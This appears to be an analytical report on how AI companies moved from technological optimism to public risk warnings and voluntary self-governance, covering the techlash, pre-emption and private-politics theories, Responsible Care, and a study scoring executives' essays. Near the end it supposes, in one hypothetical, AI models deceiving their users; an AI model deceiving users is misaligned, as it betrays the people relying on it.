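# How AI companies moved from optimism to acknowledged risk, and why they adopted self-governance

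## How AI companies moved from optimism to public warnings: terms and timeline

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now speak publicly about its dangers and publish rules for their own conduct, many of which no law requires. Neither practice was common at the start of the 2010s. Some of these companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Meta (then Facebook), were large technology businesses before the current wave of AI. Others began as AI laboratories, namely OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; its rival Anthropic; and DeepMind, which Google owns. Between 2018 and 2026, they published ethical principles, withdrew products, signed warnings and made pledges to governments. They also backed away from some of these commitments, as when Google deleted a promise it had made more than six years earlier.

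### The early 2010s and the techlash

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) uses two company mottos to capture the mood of the early 2010s, Facebook's "move fast and break things" and Google's "do not be evil". Optimism about technology was widespread, at least among elites, and most technologists and journalists ignored the scholars who had long written about its harms. A series of controversies followed. During the 2016 US presidential election, fraudulent stories spread across social media, and many commentators blamed Facebook for Donald Trump's victory. The same year, the news organisation ProPublica found that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested information from millions of Facebook users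 without their knowledge to target political advertisements. Journalists also revealed that year that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven, and that the data company Palantir was developing software to help US immigration authorities deport people. The growing public hostility to large technology companies became known as the "techlash", which Oxford Dictionaries and the *Financial Times* both picked as a word of the year for 2018.

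Many people in the industry and in universities blamed the trouble on a lack of ethics and began writing ethical principles. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Another analysis, from 2019, found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide. Although 2018 is a convenient starting date, some industry leaders were talking about danger before the public turned against the industry. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim of reducing an "existential threat" from AI. A year later, Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI, a joint body on good practice.

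### Five terms

**Technological optimism** is the view that technology is the main driver of human progress, and that its harms are minor or that more technology will fix them. When a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, about climate change in September 2019, he said "you can invent your way out of any box". The philosopher John Danaher (2022), in *Techno-Optimism*, treats this remark as a classic case and defines the view more carefully. He says a techno-optimist thinks that good outweighs bad in the world, or will do so, and that technology is a large part of the reason. In the strongest form of the view, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and technology is both necessary and sufficient for that, while in the weakest, good may prevail by a small margin, with technology as one important contributor. Peter Königs, in a reply to Danaher, thinks that even the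 weakest form is too demanding, since a person can believe that technology improves the world without believing that the world is, or will be, good on balance.

Someone who holds a weak form of optimism can sincerely warn about AI, so an executive's warning doesn't prove that the executive has stopped being optimistic. The strong form leaves less room for worry. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) quotes the technology investor Marc Andreessen's belief that there is no material problem, including those that technology itself creates, "that cannot be solved with more technology".

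**Technological realism** means publicly acknowledging that a technology carries serious risks and limits while continuing to build it. On 30 May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". All three companies went on developing more capable systems. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that hosts the statement, noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed, so the industry was not unanimous.

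The word "realism" has an older and broader sense. In March 1998, Bennahum (1998) circulated a manifesto for "technorealism", a middle way between techno-utopianism and the rejection of new technology. Its supporters saw themselves as technology critics in the way that others are food critics. A company that sells AI differs from these critics because its warnings concern its own product. It can be realistic about the risks and still be optimistic. When Google published its AI principles in *AI at Google* (2018), it called the technology's potential to improve lives "profound" and acknowledged that AI raised "equally powerful questions about its use".

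**Public pressure** is criticism or action by people outside government that threatens a company's sales, recruitment, reputation or political goodwill. It can come from customers, journalists, researchers, campaigners, voters or the company's own staff. If most people in a survey say they distrust AI companies, that is an opinion, and it becomes pressure once it threatens one of these interests. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the company's part in Project Maven, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google announced its AI principles on 7 June.

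A **regulatory gap** is a risk or activity that no binding rule yet covers, or that is covered by a rule no one enforces. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed to one in June 2020 when he said the company would not sell facial recognition technology to US police departments until a national law governed it, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Back Away From Facial Recognition Amid Bias Concerns*. That same week, Amazon stopped police use of its own system for a year. New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) reports that Amazon did so to give Congress time to act.

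Such gaps arise partly because laboratories innovate faster than legislatures and bureaucracies can respond, which lawyers call the "pacing problem." *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that the problem with AI goes deeper than delay, because governments lack the technical means to turn a legal aim, such as non-discrimination, into a requirement that engineers can test. If governments leave that job to industry, the paper argues, private bodies will make value choices that ought to belong to the public. (Clark works at Anthropic, so the argument comes partly from inside the industry.) Gaps can also reopen after a change of government. President Trump, soon after taking office in January 2025, rescinded an executive order by President Joe Biden that had required developers to share test results that pointed to serious risks (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI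 for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

**Self-governance** means the rules, bodies and limits that a company adopts for its own AI work without being legally required to. Google's 2018 AI principles, for example, set out seven objectives and listed four kinds of applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and certain forms of surveillance. Other companies have set up ethics teams and advisory boards and, later, adopted policies on testing for dangerous capabilities.

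Self-governance is less separate from government than the term suggests. In July 2023, seven companies made promises at the White House that included having independent experts test their systems before release. The official fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the administration had "secured" these commitments, was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a similar case, in which Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to let a US government centre assess early versions of their models. Courts cannot enforce a voluntary commitment as such, but a company may have reason to make one when the government could legislate instead.

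### Belief, speech and conduct

Discussions of "what AI companies think" tend to conflate what executives believe, what they say and what their companies do. Each can change independently, and some are much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

Beliefs are the hardest to establish. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025, and scored each for its trust in technology as the superior answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina states that the scores are rough guides to patterns in language, not objective measures of anyone's beliefs. That caution applies to every study of public statements, since speakers choose their words for an audience. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023 as OpenAI's chief executive. In February 2025 he told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Adamson and Madhani (2025)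 reported the remark from a summit in Paris, in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. The two statements are compatible, because one can want a worldwide effort against extinction and also think that Europe already has enough rules. They show a change of emphasis, but they don't establish whether Altman's estimate of the danger had changed.

Conduct is easier to observe, but announcements can make changes look larger than they are. The facial recognition withdrawals of June 2020 followed the police killing of George Floyd, and Meyer and Murray (2020), in *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem*, took them as evidence that chief executives' statements after the killing were more than talk. That seems fair for IBM, which gave up its general-purpose facial recognition software, but is less clear for Microsoft. Smith promised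 that Microsoft would not sell the technology to police departments, but also said it never had, so the promise restricted only future sales.

Dropped promises need the same care. On 4 February 2025, Google published new AI principles without the passages on weapons and surveillance. The deletion gave Google more freedom to act, but it does not by itself show that Google then built a weapon. The name "Google" also covers people who disagree with each other. In April 2018, it included both the employees who petitioned against Project Maven and the managers who had taken on the work.

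### Timeline

Two changes in context help explain the dates. The first was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which, according to Hadfield and Clark, brought large generative models into public view. Until then, the industry's principles had mostly concerned narrower systems, such as those that recognise faces or sort job applicants.

The other change was political. Governments held a series of international summits on AI, and the focus shifted from safety towards innovation. Britain hosted the first, on safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the next, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish how they assess the risks of their technology and which risks they consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases (The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024). In Paris in February 2025, the US vice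 president, JD Vance, told delegates "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", which he contrasted with AI safety, the title of the conference "a couple of years ago" (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). The United States then did not sign a declaration on responsible AI that more than 60 countries signed, including China. The host, President Emmanuel Macron of France, also wanted an optimistic summit centred on innovation and investment (University of Arizona, *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*, 2025).

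| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google publishes AI principles that rule out weapons and some surveillance |
| June 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft halt or limit facial recognition for police |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the extinction statement |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
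| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make safety commitments in Seoul |
| 4 February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance |
| 11 February 2025 | At the Paris summit, Vance puts AI opportunity ahead of AI safety |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government testing before release |
| Later in 2026 | Incidents involving AI agents, calls for a slowdown and new White House commitments |

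### Three questions

We can't observe beliefs directly, so we have to judge whether attitudes at AI companies shifted mainly by what the companies said. We also need to compare statements from the same company, or at least the same kind of document, at different dates. Otherwise, we could mistake a change in who is speaking for a change of mind. Anthropic and OpenAI did not exist in 2012, and an industry that includes them will sound more worried about AI even if nobody at Google or Amazon has reconsidered anything.

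Public criticism and the absence of law are the two causes most often suggested for AI companies' self-governance. Events at Google in 2018 fit the first explanation well, since a petition and resignations came before the company's principles. But the order of events is weak evidence when several possible causes are present at once. In July 2023, companies faced public alarm, there were no federal rules, and the White House was openly preparing some. Companies may also have been sincerely worried, or have hoped that a voluntary promise would make a stricter law less likely.

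It can take years to tell whether a company will keep a pledge. Google's weapons pledge looked durable for six years and eight months before the company dropped it. A company can also break a promise while leaving it on its website, which outsiders can discover only by comparing its conduct with the wording.

No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Speeches and essays record what executives chose to say, as do company reports to investors, which are written under the threat of lawsuits. Case histories put events in order, but they cannot show what would have happened in 2018 without the petition. Surveys and experiments can measure what the public wants, or how people react to a company's promise, but not whether any board took notice. Lobbying records show which laws a company tried to stop or weaken, which is evidence about its motives. Checks on published promises come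 closest to measuring what companies did, but they show almost nothing about why the companies made those promises.

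## Why a company might limit itself before the law requires it

When a company turns down a customer or pays for safety tests that no law requires, it seems to act against its own interest. Economists and sociologists had studied such behaviour for decades, often in polluting industries, before AI companies began publishing principles. Their work suggests several motives. A company may want to make a law less likely, or to satisfy critics who can hurt it directly. It may be copying other companies, or making a show of restraint that changes little. Its founders and staff may be sincerely worried. It may also expect warnings and rules to attract customers or burden smaller rivals. A company can have several of these motives at once, but each implies something different about when the company will limit itself and when it will stop.

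### Heading off a law

A technical director of the US home appliance makers' association said that the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote the remark in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and build an economic model of the strategy. In the model, companies first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to inform themselves, organise and lobby for a law. If they do, the companies lobby against them, and the contest determines how strict the law is. The companies then sell their goods under whatever limits apply.

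Campaigning for a law is hard, so consumers will accept a voluntary limit weaker than the law they could have won. If campaigning is so hard that nobody would attempt it, the companies offer nothing. As it gets easier, they have to offer more. Beyond a certain point they may give up on voluntary limits, because a limit strict enough to prevent the campaign would cost them more than fighting it. A growing threat of law should therefore lead companies to restrain themselves more, except where the law is coming anyway.

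Maxwell and colleagues tested this on 17 toxic chemicals whose release US law did not then restrict. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, had more members. The economists used membership to measure the threat of new laws, and allowed for the possibility that pollution affected who joined. The result fits their theory, but members could also have shamed or boycotted polluters, so it doesn't show whether companies were responding to that threat.

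They conclude that, under certain conditions, voluntary action leaves both sides better off than a political fight would. The conclusion depends on voluntary limits being binding, for example because a company has built them into its factories. AI principles are easier to undo. Google dropped its weapons pledge by publishing a new version of its principles.

### Pressure without a law

Activists can also pressure a company directly instead of going through the government, which the political economist David Baron calls "private politics". *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron 2001) distinguishes between companies that act responsibly for profit, out of altruism, or because an activist threatens them. The activist has power because the public might support the cause.

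*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, at sea. Greenpeace activists, accompanied by journalists, occupied the platform in 1995. A boycott cut sales at German Shell stations by 20 to 30%, and by as much as 40% in some areas, and Shell gave up the plan in June. The chairman of Shell Germany had cited studies that found sinking was the best option for the environment. Private politics, such as this boycott, rewards conduct that the public approves of, which is not necessarily the conduct that does the least harm.

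Shell was a good target because drivers could easily buy petrol elsewhere. Baron thinks companies that sell machine tools to other businesses have less to fear. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with many competitors is more exposed than AI software built into a client's factory. AI companies also depend on scarce engineers, who can put pressure on them by leaving, just as drivers could put pressure on Shell by buying elsewhere.

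The success rate of such campaigns is hard to establish. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. But counting campaigns would understate their influence, because companies change policies in advance to avoid becoming targets, much as Congress rewrites bills a president might veto.

A responsible image can also attract pressure. In 1997 the oil company BP broke with much of its industry by calling for action on climate change, and Greenpeace praised the company. Greenpeace later used BP's responsible image to campaign against the company's Arctic drilling, and a campaigner said the image had supplied "the impetus to push them to fulfill the implicit promises". In 2002 BP left the group lobbying to open an Alaskan wildlife refuge to drilling. A company that publishes AI principles likewise gives its critics a standard to hold it to.

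### What a voluntary measure is worth

A voluntary measure can be worth more to a company when the law it might prevent is more likely to pass. If a proposed law would cost a company $500 million and has a 40% chance of passing, its expected cost is $200 million. A voluntary measure that halved that chance would reduce the expected cost to $100 million, so it would be worth up to $100 million to the company. If the law had only a 5% chance of passing, its expected cost would be $25 million, and halving that chance would be worth up to $12.5 million.

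Reputation adds another term:

**V = p × r × L + R**

Here *p* is the chance that the law passes if the company doesn't adopt the measure, *r* is the fraction by which the measure reduces that chance, and *L* is what the law would cost the company. *R* is the measure's positive or negative effect on sales, recruitment and goodwill. *V* is the most the company should pay for the measure. Throughout the table, *L* is $500 million and *r* is one half. The other figures are invented.

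| Situation | Chance of law | Saving from halving it | Reputational effect | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law likely, little criticism | 40% | $100m | $0 | $100m |
| Law unlikely, little criticism | 5% | $12.5m | $0 | $12.5m |
| Law unlikely, strong criticism | 5% | $12.5m | +$40m | $52.5m |
| Strong criticism also makes law more likely | 20% | $50m | +$40m | $90m |
| Law unlikely, government punishes caution | 5% | $12.5m | −$40m | −$27.5m |

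Public criticism can raise the value of a measure in two ways, by increasing what the company would lose if it did nothing and by making a law more likely. This is one reason it's so hard to separate the effect of criticism from the effect of the lack of a law. In the last row, a government denies contracts or favours to companies it considers too cautious. The measure then has negative value, so the company would refuse it even if it cost nothing.

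The sum may also explain why companies drop promises. A measure that costs $60 million is worth having in the first row but not in the second. If the company can cancel the measure, we should expect it to do so once the law becomes unlikely, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the danger.

The least certain number is the one-half reduction in the chance of a law. When a law is almost certain, a voluntary measure may barely reduce that chance. If the chance is 90% and the measure reduces it by only a tenth, the saving is $45 million, less than half the saving in the first row. Voluntary action could even encourage a law by showing that the restraint is affordable. A later section covers survey experiments on whether voluntary action reduces public demand for a law.

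### Why companies may prefer to act together

When a law fails to pass, every company in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Suppose five companies face the law with the 40% chance of passing, and each can spend $60 million on a measure that lowers that chance by four percentage points. If all five do so, the chance falls to 20%, and each spends $60 million to save an expected $100 million. If only four act, the chance falls to 24%, and the fifth saves an expected $80 million without spending anything. A company that acts alone spends $60 million to save an expected $20 million. Each company therefore does better by leaving the work to the others, although all five would gain if they all acted.

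An AI developer that holds back a model for months of testing pays for the tests and may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait.

In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies that act separately can still head off a law if each knows that its own refusal to limit itself would set off a campaign for one. But they succeed in fewer circumstances than companies that coordinate, so the economists argue that competition law should let companies agree on voluntary limits. The advantage of coordinating helps to explain the appeal of joint pledges like those at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, though such pledges work only if the companies that sign them keep them. The difficulty of acting alone also gives a company that wants to be careful a reason to ask for a law, which would bind its rivals too.

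### Imitation, decoupling and ethics washing

Managers can rarely put numbers on the chance of a law or the damage from a scandal, so they may instead look at what similar companies do. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a sociology article first published in 1983, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which makes copying a safe choice. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring the same standards to different employers.

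In 2018 there was no settled view of what a responsible AI company should do, so a company could look to a competitor's list of principles for guidance. Two 2019 reviews cited by Green found that AI guidelines widely agreed on broad values such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Imitation could explain this agreement, but so could pressure from the same critics on every company. Close copying of one company's wording soon after its publication would be stronger evidence of imitation.

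Companies may also adopt rules that have little to do with their daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations take on departments, programmes and procedures because society considers them proper, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. Since these procedures often make work less efficient, organisations keep them separate from daily work and avoid inspecting too closely, a practice called decoupling. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. An AI company's ethics team could review products conscientiously without having the power to stop one, while the chief executive sincerely believed that the company was managing the risks properly.

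Ethics washing is a harsher charge because it is about intent. Green argues that technology companies use the language of ethics to reduce scrutiny and avoid rules that would require real concessions. In this view, the principles are too abstract to settle a decision, and the companies' ethics boards can't veto projects. Talk of better design by individual engineers draws attention away from business models that depend on collecting vast amounts of data. Employees who work on ethics feel pressure to propose only what fits how the company makes money.

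An ethnographic study of Silicon Valley, cited by Green, found that people at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation needed to hold off government rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on a European Commission expert group on AI that had 52 members, 4 of them ethicists. His task was to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry representatives had them removed. These insider accounts bear directly on motive, though they cover only a few settings. Green also points out that Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms, yet invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supported military surveillance in the West Bank. This is evidence that Microsoft's conduct didn't match its words, but it doesn't establish that the company wrote its principles to deceive.

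In 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in an AI ethics group at MIT, described "ethical AI" as a strategy to avoid enforceable law. Some readers objected that he had ignored the many people who used ethics to expose and resist harm, but Green reports that several prominent critics of the industry sided with Ochigame and did not regard their own work as "AI ethics." A company can also want to avoid a law and change its conduct for that reason, as the falling toxic emissions suggest. A desire to escape regulation therefore doesn't by itself prove ethics washing, which also requires that the company's conduct stayed much the same.

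### Sincere concern and commercial advantage

OpenAI's founders spoke of an existential threat in 2015, before the techlash, so hostility to big technology companies can't have prompted that warning. The warning might still have served their interests, since the project attracted more than $1 billion in donations from technology executives and companies, according to Green. Sincere motives are often hard to tell apart from commercial ones. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson show that when staff want to do good, a company can profit by letting them correct social harms and keeping part of the value they create. They also find that, in some settings, a company can profit by lobbying for bad rules and then acting as a good citizen under them.

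The best evidence of sincere concern would be a company accepting a loss with no hope of a return, such as by shelving a profitable model that no outsider knows about. The public would rarely hear of such a decision. A company that keeps building AI may still be sincere, because its founders may believe that the world is safer with a careful company leading the field.

Warning about its own technology can also help a company commercially. A developer that calls its future systems dangerous implies to investors and customers that they will be powerful, and a reputation for care can distinguish a company whose products resemble its competitors'. BP hoped to benefit from its reputation in a similar way. Baron reports that an assistant to its chief executive noted how little petrol prices differed between brands and said that customers chose partly by what they thought of the company.

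A company may even want a strict law if the law would hurt its rivals more. Thomas Lyon, one of the economists behind the pre-emption model, gives the example of the chemical company DuPont in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). By the 1980s DuPont earned little on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and it led in developing substitutes. A 1987 treaty required countries to halve CFC production by 1999. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs altogether by 1999, which signalled to governments that a complete ban was affordable. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and DuPont gained more than any other company. Although DuPont's motive was self-interested, Lyon thinks the environmental benefit probably outweighed any loss of competition.

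In AI, the worry is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A testing rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion, and 20% from one with sales of $100 million. A company that wants to burden smaller rivals should support binding rules, whereas one trying to head off a law should oppose them. Lobbying records, which a later section examines, can help distinguish the two motives.

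### Responsible Care, a test without sanctions

The best-known test of industry self-regulation comes from the US chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and few people distinguished one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider unsafe. Lyon quotes an earlier president of the association, who called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

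Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required waste-reduction programmes, for instance, but let each company set its own targets. Companies graded their own progress and sent the results to the association, and no outsider had to check them. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

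King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. They used official emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, and they polluted more than others in the same lines of business.

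After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, but that method could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during those years. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' progress, and more confident that it did not speed it up. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, and may have improved in ways the data missed, such as fewer accidents. The programme might also have helped indirectly, by turning critics' attention to companies outside it.

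The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Together with the evidence from the 17 chemicals, this suggests that outside pressure changed what chemical plants did, while signing the industry's code added little. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which by one account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. That institute had the support of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings on a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

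Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes usually combine independent checks with a threat from government or campaigners.

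As in the early Responsible Care program, companies that made AI pledges in 2023 and 2024 promised to have procedures and often chose their own thresholds. But the results of the AI pledges are harder for outsiders to measure. Chemical plants had to report their emissions by law, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

### Telling the explanations apart

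A published principle or pledge fits every one of these explanations. The table lists observations that would favour one over the others.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Pre-emption | The company acts when a bill gains support and retreats when the bill fails, while public criticism stays the same |
| Private politics | The company gives way to customers or staff although no law is in prospect, and the most exposed companies move first |
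| Imitation | Companies with different products and critics adopt similar wording soon after a leader does |
| Decoupling or ethics washing | Budgets, product releases and sales stay the same after the promise; for ethics washing, internal records also show an intent to deflect criticism or law |
| Sincere concern | The company accepts a loss that outsiders would not have noticed, or keeps a limit after the pressure has gone |
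| Marketing or burdening rivals | Warnings appear mainly in sales and fundraising, or the company backs binding rules that it already meets and smaller rivals can't afford |

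## What company texts and executives' essays show

Executives' essays and company web pages are dated, so researchers can compare what the same person or company wrote in different years. One study scored essays sentence by sentence and found that most of the essayists grew more enthusiastic about technology from one text to the next. Another counted words on OpenAI's website and found that it came to mention safety and risk far more often. These findings can both be true because a chief executive's essay and a company's safety documentation have different readers and purposes.

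### Scoring the essays

Pérez-Urbina looked for what the study calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems. It has four components, each taken from an earlier critic of technology. "Tech goggles" are the habit of seeing social questions as technical ones, as when an engineer reduces fairness to a number. "Solutionism" is the expectation that a complicated problem has a single fix, such as AI tutors for unequal schooling. "Techno-chauvinism" is the belief that technology is the best remedy in any context. The "cult of technology" is a near-religious faith in technology's power.

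The study began with 19 people who have power over how AI is funded, built and sold. Most were chief executives or chief technology officers at the five companies with the largest shares of the generative model market: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Pérez-Urbina added the two top executives of the chipmaker Nvidia, the managing partners of four venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, who both have large public followings.

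In March 2025, Pérez-Urbina searched for book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words published since 2017, and found 32 texts. Pérez-Urbina ranked the writers by how much they had written and on how many dates, kept the seven who passed a threshold, and chose two texts by each. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were not included because they had published nothing eligible. They mostly speak through interviews and social media, which the study excluded.

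| Author | First text | Second text | Trust in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2024, newspaper article | September 2024, personal website | Rose |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | November 2023, remarks at a safety summit | October 2024, essay | Rose |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | June 2023, essay | October 2023, manifesto | Rose |
| Vinod Khosla, investor | September 2017, blog post | September 2024, essay | Rose |
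| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2020, newspaper article | February 2025, company blog | Rose |
| Mustafa Suleyman, later head of Microsoft AI | September 2023, book chapter | January 2024, magazine article | Fell |
| Hemant Taneja, investor | March 2018, book chapter | January 2022, book chapter | Did not rise |

Pérez-Urbina then attached codes to individual sentences. Twelve codes mark expressions of the doctrine, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more mark ways of responding to a worry about AI, such as dismissing it or proposing a remedy. A sentence can carry several codes. "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" counts both as a vision of utopia and as a claim that technology drives progress. Statements that Pérez-Urbina considers central or forceful have a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 1. The weighted codes per 1,000 words give two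 totals, PRO for the doctrine and ANTI against it, and the totals give two scores:

**Adherence = PRO − ANTI**

**Balance = the smaller of PRO and ANTI ÷ (PRO + ANTI)**

In the paper's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, which add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 to PRO. Responses that reinforce the doctrine when addressing worries add 2, for a PRO total of 10. ANTI is 5, with 1 point for contradicting the doctrine and 4 for responses such as admitting a risk. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. A balance of 0 means a text is completely one-sided and 0.5 means it is evenly split, so this author favours technology but also treats the other side fairly.

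### Results

The typical text leaned moderately towards technology, but the range was wide. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is near the pro-technology end. It calls the precautionary principle, which holds that people should hold back a technology until they understand its dangers, "our enemy", and it is the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledges no concerns. Amodei's remarks explaining Anthropic's safety framework to the 2023 summit in Britain are at the other end. Pérez-Urbina also found a milder "benign techno-optimism" in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Suleyman's 2024 article, which combine high hopes with an insistence that people and institutions must steer the technology. Pérez-Urbina suspects that even this version could help the industry remain in charge of its own oversight.

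Five of the seven authors scored higher for adherence in their second text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. The four highest scores (Altman, Andreessen, Khosla and Pichai) and the two lowest (Amodei and Suleyman) all date from after ChatGPT's release, so Pérez-Urbina describes polarisation as well as growing enthusiasm.

Pichai's two articles show the clearest contrast. In "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI", published in the *Financial Times* in 2020, he wrote that good rules would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In "A golden age of innovation", a 2025 post on Google's blog about the Paris summit, he wrote that successful policy addresses risks "without stymying innovation, progress and the positive impacts". The first article leaned slightly against the doctrine and the second strongly towards it. Pichai still mentioned risks in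 2025, but he had also begun to judge regulation by whether it might hold back innovation.

In all 13 texts that acknowledged a risk, the author managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. In a 2022 chapter, Taneja warns of the damage that "a biased or rogue artificial intelligence" could do, while arguing that companies whose technology does good "will win in the years to come". Pérez-Urbina finds this pattern insidious when the proposed remedy is technical, because repetition makes more technology seem the natural answer to harmful technology.

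We would expect technological realism to produce essays that raise a danger and then propose a remedy, so the finding is less damning than it sounds. It would be strange for an essay to raise a danger and then drop the subject, and a chief executive who saw no acceptable answer would presumably stop building the product. It is more useful to ask whether the proposed remedy would constrain the company. A law or an outside inspector would, while a promise of better engineering might not.

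### Problems with the scores

The dates in the table limit what the study can show about change since 2018. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after, and Khosla is an investor. The study's only evidence that the head of an AI company became more enthusiastic after ChatGPT is therefore two articles by Pichai, written five years apart for different publications.

Altman's score rose within two months. In July 2024, he asked in the *Washington Post* who would control AI, and in an essay that September he looked forward to shared prosperity "to an unimaginable degree". His view of technology is very unlikely to have changed that much over one summer. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect a text's purpose and audience rather than a change of conviction.

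With so few texts, chance could also produce some of the patterns. If every author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would rise about 23% of the time. Ten of the 14 texts date from after ChatGPT, so most extreme scores should come from that period anyway. Six texts drawn at random would all come from it about 7% of the time. Pérez-Urbina notes that four of the five texts that most often dismiss concerns also date from after ChatGPT, but a random draw of five would on average include three or four.

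The weights are Pérez-Urbina's own judgement, and the paper describes no second coder who checked the sentence labels. Pérez-Urbina openly describes the paper as the work of "a concerned techno-optimist" who opposes the doctrine.

The treatment of remedies is the biggest difficulty for a reader who wants to know whether executives take danger seriously. Admitting a risk adds 1 to ANTI, and proposing a non-technical remedy, such as a law, adds 2. Proposing a technical remedy adds 2 to PRO, and even acknowledging an outsider's criticism adds 1 to PRO. Suppose that Amodei added eight sentences to a 2,000-word essay, four admitting that AI models might deceive their users and four describing research on how to detect the deception. ANTI would rise by 2 and PRO by 4, so the essay would score as more devoted to technology than it did without them. The scheme suits Pérez-Urbina's purpose of finding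 out whether executives look beyond technology for answers. But an author who becomes more worried and starts writing about safety research can also score as more devoted to technology.

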